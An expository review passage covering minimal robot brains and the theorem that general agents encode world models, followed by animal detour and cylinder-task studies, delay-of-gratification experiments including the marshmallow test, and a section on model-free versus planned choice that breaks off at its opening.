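*Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (Amir, Rabinovich and Bruckstein, 2023) shows that a single bit of memory can make a difference to a robot that must keep visiting every square of a rectangular grid without obstacles. A robot with no memory does the same thing every time it stands on a given square, so to patrol the grid it must follow one closed loop that passes through each square once. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so a closed loop has an even number of steps. A three-by-three grid has nine squares and therefore no such loop, so a robot without memory cannot patrol it, however far it can see. With one bit of memory and a view of only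 the neighbouring squares, a robot can patrol a rectangular grid of any size using an algorithm given in the paper.

### The smallest sufficient robot brain

One can also fix a robot's sensors and task, then look for the smallest brain that can do the task. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) describes a brain as a set of internal states, a rule that updates the state with each observation, and a policy that chooses actions based on the state. A brain that stores its entire history of actions and observations can run any policy. For a given policy, one can then merge histories into a single state, as long as that state still determines the current action and, given the next observation, the next state. When no more histories can be merged, the brain is minimal for that policy, and under fairly general conditions it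 is the only minimal one.

In one example, gates divide a ring-shaped area into regions, each with one red and one green gate, and the robot must keep going round in the same direction. Three states are enough: a starting state, "last saw red" and "last saw green". After red, the robot moves in a way that lets it pass only green gates, and after green, only red gates. Its states don't record which region it is in or how many there are.

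In another example, from *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025), a robot starts on one of four squares joined in a zigzag, so that the way from the first to the last is right, up, right. The robot doesn't know where it starts, and its sensor detects only whether it is on the last square. The states of the minimal brain correspond to the sets of squares where the robot might be. The paper relates this to the *good regulator theorem*, an older result often taken to mean that whatever controls a system must model it. But the correspondence depends on requiring the brain to recognise sequences of observations that cannot occur. A robot that just alternates right and up until its sensor detects the last square will also get there from every square, without keeping track of where it might be.

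These results concern what a brain needs to carry out a policy, not what it takes to find one. Blum and Kozen devised the policy for their maze robot themselves, so LaValle calls them its "planner". The requirements also grow with the number of tasks. Sakcak and colleagues proved that a brain that supports several policies must distinguish two histories if any of those policies treats them differently. A robot with one task can ignore most of its surroundings, but very little of them if it might have to do almost anything there.

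### Why agents with many goals must encode a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that competence at enough different goals requires a kind of world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and is used for anything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to a particular next state.

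The proofs assume that the surroundings have finitely many states, that each state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the state in full. There are at least two actions. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging point, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent chooses its actions based on the goal and its history. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

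The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that a step east from a certain icy square succeeds with a probability of 0.8, and an observer wants to learn this probability from the agent's behaviour. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require it to return to the square ten times and step east each time, but one succeeds if at most r of the steps succeed, and the other if more than r do. The agent can't influence the ice, but its actions show which alternative it is pursuing. When r is 7, the better bet is "more than 7", which comes true 68 per cent of the time. When r is 8, the better bet is "at most 8", which comes true 62 per cent of the time. An ideal agent therefore switches at r = 8, from which the observer can infer that the probability is close to 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model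 from the policy alone.

More trials give a finer estimate, and an imperfect agent gives a blurrier one, because it may switch too early or too late. With P̂ as the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the icy step, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.006 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may encode nothing about the event.

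The theorem places no constraint on an agent whose goals are all settled by its next action. To do as well as possible, such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If it steps east instead of north, we can infer that east is at least as likely to succeed, but east might always work, or might never work if north never does either. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind do not narrow down any single probability. The theorem places no constraint on B either, but for a different reason. B's goal lies several steps away, but B fails completely in the cup, so δ is 1 and the bound rules nothing out.

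They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as the theorem would predict, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. Two later papers relax the requirement that the agent see the full state of its environment. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, does so for settings that can be reset and probed repeatedly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the result to less general agents.

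### What the proofs leave open about real navigators

The world model in this theorem may be quite unlike C's map. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If D, the agent with a table of moves, had a vast table covering every history and every goal, it would meet the theorem's conditions, and anyone could recover the probabilities from its table by the same bets. But the modelling would have been done by whoever wrote the table, not by D. Researchers looking for planning in trained networks therefore study how the networks produce their choices.

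The theorem is even harder to apply to an animal. Researchers can't ask a rat to choose between two bets on the outcome of its next hundred visits to a corner, and a rat's surroundings are neither fixed nor fully visible to it. An animal that solves a few detours has shown far less than near-optimal success at the goals the proof uses. Failure isn't good evidence that an animal lacks a model of its surroundings either, since it might know the layout of a maze perfectly well but plan badly.

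The limits on memory concern the worst case. A laptop is a finite automaton, so there is some maze it cannot navigate. But a laptop with a billion bits of memory has K possible states, where K is a number with about 300 million digits, and the proof shows only that such a maze exists with at most K + 1 junctions. Nobody should expect to come across that maze. Knowing the smallest brain sufficient for a task also does not show that an animal which performs the task has that kind of brain, because the animal may have evolved a more capable one than the task requires.

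The bug algorithms also have a practical use in identifying uninformative experiments. From the bump at X, Bug2 and a planner both reach the food in 13 steps, so an observer who saw only that part of the route could not tell them apart. A lopsided cup would distinguish them. If the back wall runs ten squares further north, Bug2 still turns left and takes 33 steps from the bump, while a planner that knows the layout goes south and takes 13. An animal that reliably chose the short side, whichever side that was, would be using information that Bug2 lacks, although it might just have seen where the wall ended.

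## Animals at barriers: experiments on detours

Köhler (1925) reported in *The Mentality of Apes* that his chimpanzees on Tenerife would get round any obstruction between them and food, as long as they could see enough of the possible routes. They did this so readily, whether over the ground, through trees or under a roof, that he learned little from watching them and more from watching a dog and some hens.

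He led the dog into a blind alley two metres long and put food down beyond the railing at its closed end. She seemed to hesitate for a moment, then turned and ran out of the alley and round the fence in one smooth curve. At another fence, he threw food some distance past the wire, and she again ran round at once. But when he dropped the food just outside the wire, directly in front of her, she pushed at the fence with her nose and stayed where she was, although she had run round only a little earlier. Losing sight of food did not trouble her nearly as much. When he threw some out of a window and shut it, she ran out of the door and round the house to find it.

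Köhler thought the idea of going round had not occurred to her because the food was so near and she was concentrating on its smell. This was only one dog, but the finding has held up in other species. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, list chicks, toads, long-tailed macaques and human infants among the animals that find a detour easier when the goal is further away.

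The hens mostly rushed back and forth in front of the wire. None managed a detour that began by leading away from the food, so they behaved much like the greedy agent B with some random steps added. Sometimes the rushing took a hen to a place where the way round was shorter, and she might then run the rest of it without a break. Köhler argued that an animal that has solved the problem makes one continuous run, while an animal that gets there by luck makes separate movements that happen to add up to a route. A continuous run is good evidence against luck, but it doesn't show how the animal found the route, since an animal can also run a memorized route without a break. His hens also weren't a fair sample of what chickens can do, since later researchers saw chicks make detours within a few days of hatching.

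### Fences, cylinders and swing doors

Kabadayi and colleagues counted at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. In some, the animal loses sight of the goal on the way, as jumping spiders and octopuses have done. These studies provide more evidence about memory and planning. Researchers mostly use the others, in which the goal stays in view throughout, to study inhibitory control.

The oldest set-up is a fence, often V-shaped, with the animal on one side and the food on the other. The *cylinder task* uses a tube with food in the middle and an opening at each end. The animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube, then gets a transparent one of the same shape. A trial counts as correct if the animal goes straight to an open end, and as an error if it first touches the front of the tube. It can still take the food after an error. In the *swing-door task*, by contrast, an error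 puts the food out of reach. The food sits behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks it away, so the animal has to open the other door and reach across.

Many animals, including cats, dogs, chicks and mice, do better at an opaque barrier than at a transparent one of the same shape. Kabadayi, Jacobs and Osvath (2017), in *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens*, found that raven chicks had more trouble reaching round a clear barrier than a mesh one, and that the trouble faded as they grew up. The usual explanation is that the sight of the food pulls the animal towards it, but a clear barrier is also harder to recognise as a barrier. Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, put mice in a shallow pool with a clear, striped or opaque V-shaped barrier between them and a platform they could climb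 onto. The clear barrier was the hardest, and performance also depended on which barriers the mice had met before. Most mice kept turning to the same side of their own bodies, as one would expect from a habit.

The two explanations are hard to separate even with an ordinary fence. Chicks get round a fence with horizontal bars more easily than one with vertical bars. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that vertical bars give a moving chick a better view of the goal. *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species* (Potrich, Orsini and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to chicks seeing vertical bars less clearly as an obstacle.

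The shape of the barrier matters too. Dogs and goats do better when they start inside a V with the food outside than when they start outside with the food inside, even though the route is the same in reverse. An animal inside the V has to begin by walking away from the food, like the agent in the cup, while one outside can aim past the tip of an arm and hardly has to retreat. If backtracking were the main difficulty, starting inside should be harder. A likely reason dogs do worse from outside is that they avoid going into narrow spaces.

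### Thirty-six species and the size of their brains

In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tried to rank species on such tests, using results from 567 animals of 36 species: 23 primates, six other mammals and seven birds. Each animal that did the cylinder task had ten trials with the clear tube. Many also did the *A-not-B task*, in which an animal finds food in the same container several times and then watches the experimenter move the food to another. Searching the old container counts as an error.

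The great apes did best. Across all the species, absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other factor MacLean and colleagues examined. Brain size relative to body size predicted success only among the primates, and social group size was a weak predictor. MacLean and colleagues suggested that the additional neurons in larger brains allow for new areas that can take on inhibitory functions.

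Only seven of the species in the earlier study were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus *Corvus*. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, using the same procedure (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table combines their results with those of the ten best species from the earlier study.

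| Species | Correct trials (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95 | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1 | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 | 127.1 |
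| Western scrub jay | 76.7 | 2.9 |

A gorilla's brain is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's, but the jackdaws scored slightly higher, so a large brain is not necessary for a high score. Brain size may still matter within a group of related animals, since it predicted the scores of the ten bird species tested so far. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025), the link between scores and brain size in the original data was significant among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals, though the data included few other mammals.

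There are too few errors and trials to rank the species at the top of the table reliably. The jackdaws made three errors in 100 trials and the ravens none in 50. Even if ravens made an error in one trial in twenty on average, as the bonobos did, they would have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 independent trials without an error.

Some researchers have proposed that performance on the cylinder task depends on the number of neurons, which crows pack densely into their small brains. Parrots are a problem for this proposal because they have about as many neurons in the relevant part of the brain as crows do, but did poorly on the task. Yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) points out that parrots, like apes and crows, are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward. Either holding back a movement and waiting for a reward are separate abilities, or the cylinder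 task is a poor test of at least one of them.

### What a peck at the plastic means

The argument that the cylinder tests inhibitory control relies on the training with the opaque tube. An animal that has passed this stage knows how to get the food out. If it then bumps into the clear tube, the reasoning goes, the sight of the food must have been too tempting for it to act on what it knew.

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that MacLean and colleagues' results gave no insight into how self-control evolved. In the stricter sense, self-control means delaying gratification, and the cylinder task offers no smaller reward to turn down. Kabadayi and colleagues agreed, and called what the task measures "motor self-regulation". Even that term may be too strong, because holding back matters most when the wrong move would defeat the goal, and an animal that bumps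 into the cylinder loses only a moment. The swing-door task is the only one in which an animal loses the food by making the wrong move.

Training with an opaque tube can teach an animal where the openings are, but not that it can't reach through clear plastic. When Kabadayi and colleagues reexamined the trial-by-trial results for MacLean's seven bird species, they found that four had improved over the ten trials, as if they were still learning about the tube. Their own crows, ravens and jackdaws, which had been around transparent objects since they were young, did not improve, but had little room for improvement. Some of their few errors didn't look like attempts to get the food, because the birds only nudged the tube or seemed to be exploring how it was attached. Experience with clear materials doesn't help every species, though. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* (Lucon-Xiccato, 2024)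 describes an experiment in which guppies raised among transparent obstacles did no better at the cylinder than other guppies.

Brain lesions can show more directly what a test measures. In one study that Kabadayi and colleagues review, marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did badly at reaching around the side of a clear box, but overcame this after long practice with an opaque one. Marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to use the opaque box, but had trouble transferring what they had learned to the clear one. So a monkey may fail because it can't hold back or because it doesn't treat the two boxes as the same problem, and the standard score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

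### Pheasants that learned a routine

Animals usually do the cylinder task several times with the tube in the same position, so they might learn a routine such as "go left" instead of holding back. van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, tested this on pheasant chicks hatched on the same day. The 62 chicks in their analysis had completed every stage of the experiment:

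1. Five trials with a mealworm in an opaque cylinder, then two with a clear one.
2. Ten trials with a mealworm behind a clear upright barrier. For 37 chicks the barrier always stood in the same place. For the other 25 it alternated between the left and right of the chamber.
3. One trial with the barrier removed, to see whether the chicks would still walk round it.
4. One more trial with the clear cylinder.

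On the last opaque trial, the chicks pecked at the tube 0.6 times on average before getting the worm. They had never seen a transparent barrier before the first clear trial, and on that trial they pecked at the tube 31 times on average. Only two of the 62 chicks made no errors on that trial, and all of them made errors on the next. Under the scoring used for the other species, the chicks would have scored about 3 per cent and then zero, although they all eventually got the worm.

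In the final test, four days after the second clear trial, the chicks trained with the fixed barrier made about 58 per cent fewer pecks than they had in that trial, while those trained with the moving barrier made about 4 per cent more. Both groups had gone round a clear barrier ten times, so learning that clear plastic is solid should have helped both. Van Horik and colleagues concluded that the chicks trained with the fixed barrier had learned a routine of movements that they could use on the cylinder.

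There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The chicks with the moving barrier pecked more from the first training trial, before the difference in training could have had any effect, so the two groups may have differed by chance. The experiment also had no group without barrier training, and such a group might have improved just as much. The trial with the barrier removed tested for rigid habits. In an early experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, chickens that had made a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a new shortcut. But 26 of the 37 pheasant chicks trained with the fixed barrier walked straight through the gap, and they improved as much on the cylinder as those that didn't. If a rigid routine had caused the improvement, the birds that kept to the old route should have improved the most. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few days of training can change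 an animal's score than that the chicks learned a routine.

### Repeating the tests and comparing them

If a test measures a stable ability, an animal that does well on it should do well again a month later, and on other tests of the same ability. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that few researchers had checked either prediction. Australian magpies performed much the same on the cylinder task as juveniles and as adults, but the scores of North Island robins were not repeatable over a year.

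The evidence is mixed on whether animals' scores on different tests are correlated. In a study of 552 dogs, scores on the cylinder and two other detour tasks were positively correlated. Several other studies of dogs found no correlation between such tests, nor did studies of wolves and pheasants. In MacLean and colleagues' data, species that did well on the cylinder also tended to do well on the A-not-B task, but a later analysis of the individual animals found no correlation between the two. These results are compatible, because apes might do better than birds on both tasks if they are used to working with their hands and following experimenters' hands. The species averages would then rise together, even if a chimpanzee that did well on one task was no more likely than other chimpanzees to do well on the other. In fact, New Caledonian crows that had practised following an experimenter's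 hand did much better on the A-not-B task than crows that had not.

A missing correlation is weak evidence that two tests measure different things, because unreliable tests hide real agreement. If R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of two tests, meaning how strongly each correlates with itself on a second occasion, then the correlation one can expect to observe between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

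If two tests measure the same ability, so that the true correlation is 1, but each has a repeatability of only 0.4, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.4. The median study in Loyant and colleagues' review had 12 animals, and the median for great apes was seven. With 12 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would find no significant correlation about three times in four.

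Tests that are too easy or too hard can't be used to tell animals apart, because they all get the same score. Great apes score close to 100 per cent on the cylinder but averaged only 24 per cent on the swing door. Capuchins scored 96 per cent on the cylinder but were among three monkey species that never succeeded on the swing door. Orangutans did as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder and better than the other great apes on the swing door.

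### Ranking species by their detours

A cylinder score is a poor measure of whether an animal can reach its goal. Bug2, the wall-following robot from the mazes, would bump into the tube on every trial, follow it round to an opening and get the food, but it would score zero. A machine that ignored the food and always went to the left-hand opening would score 100 per cent without having any impulse to hold back. The score measures how directly an animal gets to the food in one particular apparatus. This is useful, but a species that is slow to stop trying to reach food through clear plastic can still be good at getting round obstacles in the wild.

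Those obstacles differ from species to species. Potrich and colleagues mention a comparison in which squirrels immediately went round a pole to reach food while dogs failed, probably because squirrels constantly go round trees and branches. Species also differ in what tempts them. In most barrier tests for fish, the goal is a shoal of their own species, so Lucon-Xiccato expects more sociable fish to find the detour harder even if their inhibitory control is just as good.

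Success is much more informative than failure in such comparisons. Five ravens were enough to show that an animal with a brain of 14.5 cubic centimetres can do as well as a chimpanzee. But an animal can fail for many reasons, and a species that comes last on one test may do well when the food is further away or the barrier is easier to see. A ranking would be more convincing if it were based on several tests and all the animals were already familiar with clear plastic, but the swing-door results suggest that the order would still depend on the choice of tests.

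Testing the same animal while changing one thing at a time avoids most of these problems. Köhler's dog had the same eyes, legs and experience whether the food lay near the fence or far from it, so not knowing the way can't explain her failure when it was near. An experimenter could measure how close the food has to be before a dog fails half the time, and then see how that distance changes with age, hunger or practice. The distance would show each dog's degree of success at detours, though comparing it with a hen's would again raise the question of whether the food tempted both animals equally.

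## Animals and children waiting for a better reward

Köhler's dog had to turn away from food she could smell to get it. In a test of delay of gratification, an animal gets a better reward if it waits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the delay reduces the value of the later reward. Psychologists and economists call this reduction *discounting*.

### Two rules for discounting

Suppose an animal can have one grape now or two grapes in ten steps' time. On the exponential rule, every step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of size A after D steps is then worth

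$$V = A\gamma^{D}$$

The two grapes are worth 2γ¹⁰, which is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.933. If γ is 0.95, they are worth 1.20 and the animal should wait. If γ is 0.90, they are worth 0.70 and the animal should take the one grape.

On the hyperbolic rule, value falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

A larger k means less patience, and the animal waits for the two grapes if k is below 0.1. This rule also predicts changes of mind. An animal with a k of 0.2 takes one grape now, because two in ten steps are worth only 0.67. If both rewards are delayed by another 20 steps, the single grape is worth 0.20 and the pair 0.29, so the animal prefers to wait for the pair. Its preference flips when the single grape is five steps away. The exponential rule never produces such a flip, because delaying both rewards equally multiplies their values by the same factor.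 Animals' choices fit the hyperbolic rule better, according to a review by Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*.

### What the tasks demand besides patience

In an *intertemporal choice task*, the animal chooses between a small reward now and a larger one after a delay. Researchers lengthen the delay until the animal picks each equally often. If it picks one grape now as often as two in 20 seconds, its hyperbolic discount rate, k, is 0.05 per second. The task needs little training, but an animal that reaches for whichever pile is bigger will look patient. Beran describes a hybrid version that also tests whether the animal can keep waiting. When the animal picks the larger reward, the pieces arrive one at a time, and they stop as soon as it eats any. Chimpanzees did better on this version than capuchin monkeys, which often picked the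 larger reward and then started eating before they had received as much as the smaller one offered.

In the *accumulation task*, there is no initial choice. Food piles up within reach until the animal starts to eat, so it has to keep holding back as the pile grows more tempting. It must also have noticed that eating stops the supply. In an *exchange task*, the animal receives a small item, keeps it uneaten (sometimes in its beak) and hands it back for something better. The animal needs a lot of training, and it must be at ease with people and willing to give up food it already has.

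The *rotating tray* avoids most of these demands. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, Brucks, Petelle and colleagues (2021) used one to test 28 parrots of four species. A sunflower seed came within reach after five seconds and stayed there, while a piece of walnut, which all the birds preferred, arrived between 5 and 60 seconds later. Taking either one ended the trial. In some control trials the walnut came first, and in others both items were seeds. The birds nearly always took the first item in both kinds of control trial, so they had not simply learned to wait for the second.

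### How long animals wait

The African grey parrots managed 29 seconds on average and 50 at most. The three macaw species averaged between 8 and 20 seconds. To pass a delay, a bird had to wait in only four of ten trials in two consecutive sessions, so a bird with a recorded limit of 50 seconds may still have taken the seed in most trials at that delay.

Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, tested cuttlefish, whose ancestors split from ours long before birds or mammals existed. Each cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp, which it preferred. All six waited, and the longest each would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, two others refused to take part, and those that waited turned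 their bodies away from the prawn, as if to distract themselves. The cuttlefish that waited longest were the quickest learners, though testing a few more animals could easily change this result.

The table combines these results with the longest waits from exchange tasks and one similar test. Brucks and colleagues list most of these waits, and those for chimpanzees come from Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2019), *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children*.

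| Species | Set-up | Reward for waiting | Longest wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | Spoken command to wait | Better food | 900 |
| Carrion crow | Exchange | Better food | 640 |
| Chimpanzee | Exchange | 40 times as much food | 480 |
| Chimpanzee | Exchange | 2 to 8 times as much food | 240 |
| Kea | Exchange | Better food | 160 |
| Cuttlefish | Two chambers | Better food | 130 |
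| Goffin's cockatoo | Exchange | Better food | 80 |
| African grey parrot | Rotating tray | Better food | 50 |
| Goffin's cockatoo | Exchange | More food | 20 |

Each figure is the record of the best individual, sometimes the only one, so it is weak evidence about the species. The chimpanzees' figures don't measure discounting well either. Under hyperbolic discounting, a chimpanzee that gives up after four minutes for eight times as much food should wait about 22 minutes for 40 times as much, but the longest wait was eight minutes. Something other than discounting, perhaps the strain of holding food without eating it, must have limited the waiting.

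Birds generally wait longer for better food than for more of the same food. With a delay of only two seconds, crows were almost 15 times as likely to exchange for better food as for more food, and cockatoos were five times as likely, though ravens showed little difference. Birds may have trouble telling amounts apart, or may prefer a small piece because it is easier to carry off and hide. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes an experiment that makes impatience a less likely explanation. Griffin, a grey parrot, learned that tokens stood for pieces of cashew. He then waited in most trials, sometimes for 15 minutes, to get three pieces instead of two or four instead of three. Other grey parrots waited only two or three seconds when real food piled up in front of them.

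Long-tailed macaques show an equally large gap between experiments. In one exchange experiment they waited for up to 600 seconds. *The effect of reward value on the performance of long-tailed macaques* (Stolla and Keupp, 2024) describes another in which seven macaques were offered three pieces of grape for one and made only one exchange between them. When six macaques were given a piece of bell pepper to hold instead, they did much better at delays of two to eight seconds. Swapping grape for pepper made the food in hand less tempting, but it also made the offer more generous, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Either way, a single exchange test would have been a bad guide to how long these monkeys can wait.

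### The marshmallow test

In the best-known experiments on waiting, the psychologist Walter Mischel tested children at a preschool on the Stanford campus. A child could eat one treat, such as a marshmallow, or wait 15 minutes for two. The children waited about six minutes on average, according to Science News' *Delaying gratification is about worldview as much as willpower*. When Mischel and his colleagues followed up with the children as teenagers, those who had waited longer tended to do better at school and socially.

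Mischel had tested more than 600 children, but his group reached only 185 for the follow-up study of exam results. The group found a link between waiting time and results only among children who could see the treat and had not been coached in how to wait. For 35 of these children, waiting time had a correlation of 0.57 with scores in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.29 to 0.76.

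In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) used data on 918 children who took a seven-minute version of the test at four and a half. They focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree. In this group, the correlation between waiting time and achievement at 15 was 0.24. It fell to 0.08 when they controlled for family background, early ability and home environment. When they also controlled for the child's skills and behaviour at the time of the test, it fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. Waiting time had almost no relation to later behaviour problems. With the background controls, children who waited between 20 seconds and two minutes did about as well at 15 as those who waited all seven minutes.

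The shorter test is a weakness, because 45 per cent of these children reached the limit and nobody knows which of them would have lasted 15 minutes. The last set of controls may also remove too much. If being good at keeping a goal in mind helps a child both to wait and to score well on tests at four, controlling for those scores removes part of the ability being studied. Even so, the drop from 0.24 to 0.08 comes from controlling for things that were in place before the test, so most of the original link probably reflects the child's circumstances and general ability.

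### Patience or good judgement

An animal may have good reasons not to wait for a better reward. A rival may take the food, a predator may turn up, or there may be something better to do with the time. So waiting times alone don't show that a child who waits 15 minutes is better at pursuing goals than one who waits three, or that a crow is better at it than a cockatoo.

Suppose the later reward has a chance h of disappearing at each step. The probability that the two grapes are still there after ten steps is (1 − h)¹⁰, so on average they are worth 2(1 − h)¹⁰. This is the exponential rule again, with 1 − h in place of γ. An animal that only wants as much food as possible should therefore refuse to wait if the risk is above about 6.7 per cent a step. An observer could not tell from its choices alone whether it was cautious or impatient.

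Even the flip in preferences can come from sensible caution. Suppose an animal thinks a place has a 40 per cent chance of being safe and a 60 per cent chance of having thieves, who take any food left there with a probability of one in five per step. Two grapes in ten steps are worth 0.93 grapes to it now, so it takes one grape immediately. If both rewards are 20 steps further off, one grape is worth 0.41 and two are worth 0.80, so it prefers the two. It would be a mistake to switch back to the one grape after 20 steps without a theft, since food that has survived that long is almost certainly safe.

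Giving up partway can be reasonable too if nobody has said how long the wait will be. Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013) reports this argument by the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable. If a reward comes after one minute half the time and after 30 minutes the other half, the average wait at the start is 15.5 minutes. After two minutes with no reward, the remaining wait is certain to be 28 minutes, so someone who was right to start waiting may now be right to stop.

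Children also adjust how long they wait to how far they can trust the adult. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, gave 28 children an art project before the marshmallow test. The experimenter promised them all better art supplies and stickers, but brought them to only half the children. According to the University of Rochester, the children who got them waited just over 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The others waited just over three minutes on average, and one of the 14 lasted the full time. The groups were small, but *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018) found the same pattern. Children waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, and 535 or 394 seconds after an adult had failed to keep a commitment, depending on how things had turned out.

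A difference in trust can produce such results even when children are equally patient. Suppose a child has a discount factor of 0.97 per minute and will keep the first marshmallow even if the second never comes. If she is sure of getting the second, waiting 15 minutes is worth 1.27 marshmallows to her. If she thinks the chance is only one in five, waiting is worth 0.76, and she should eat the first one now.

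How long an animal waits is therefore a poor measure of agency. Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues mention a comparison in which adult humans were less willing to wait for food than chimpanzees and bonobos, so this measure would rank the adults below the apes. Better evidence is whether an animal waits when waiting gets it something better and stops when it doesn't. The parrots passed this test when they took the walnut that arrived first. The capuchins that ended up with less than the smaller reward seem to have failed it, since they did worse by their own preferences, unless their first choice was only a reach towards the bigger pile.

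### Self-control and inhibitory control

Beran reserves the word "self-control" for cases that meet three conditions. The animal must know of at least two options it can get, it must want both but prefer one if all else is equal, and the preferred one must take more time or effort to get. Inhibitory control involves no such choice. Self-control may even require more activity, as when someone stays late at work for extra pay.

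Inhibition and the ability to wait could still be related, since an animal that can't resist eating a seed now won't get the walnut it could have had by waiting. In children the two are related to some extent. *Waiting for the better reward* (2021) cites studies in which children who did better on tests of inhibition were also better at waiting, and one in which six to eight weeks of group games that exercised memory and inhibition improved waiting. In human adults, according to Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, scores on different waiting tasks correlate with one another but not with scores on other tests of executive function, a group of abilities that includes inhibition.

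Among animals, parrots show the clearest split, since the same four species that scored poorly on the cylinder task waited for walnuts at the rotating tray. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed primate species' scores on five tasks. Waiting for a larger reward grouped with the A-not-B search task, while the swing door and two other tasks that involve holding back a reach formed a separate group. This supports the idea that the tasks measure more than one ability, but the grouping fits poorly with the view of Beran, who counts A-not-B as inhibition without self-control. Five tasks and a handful of species are also very little data for this kind of analysis.

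Waiting may not be a single ability. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues found no significant correlation between crows' and ravens' scores on the exchange and accumulation tasks, but the sample was small and the p-value was 0.071, so they may have missed a real link. In capuchins, there was only limited evidence that scores on the accumulation and intertemporal choice tasks were related. Until someone tests enough animals of one species on several tasks, a crow's ten-minute wait in an exchange task is only weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of delay.

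## Experiments that separate planning from habit and simple learning

A crow that waits ten minutes for better food may foresee the exchange, or it may be repeating behavior that was rewarded before. Detours can be explained in the same two ways. The theorem about world models doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a system can encode a model without using it to plan. Experimenters test how an animal chooses by changing one fact about its surroundings and seeing whether its next choice reflects the change.

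### Three ways to choose a route

Suppose a rat starts at S in this row of rooms, with cheese at one end and grain at the other.

```
cheese -- L2 -- L1 -- S -- R1 -- R2 -- grain
```

The cheese is worth 10 to the rat, and the grain is worth 6. Each room beyond the first multiplies the food's value by a discount factor of 0.9.

*Model-free* learning stores a value for each action in each place, but not where the action leads. After enough runs, going left from S has a stored value of 8.1 (10 × 0.9²) and going right has 4.86, so the rat goes left. Psychologists often explain habits this way.

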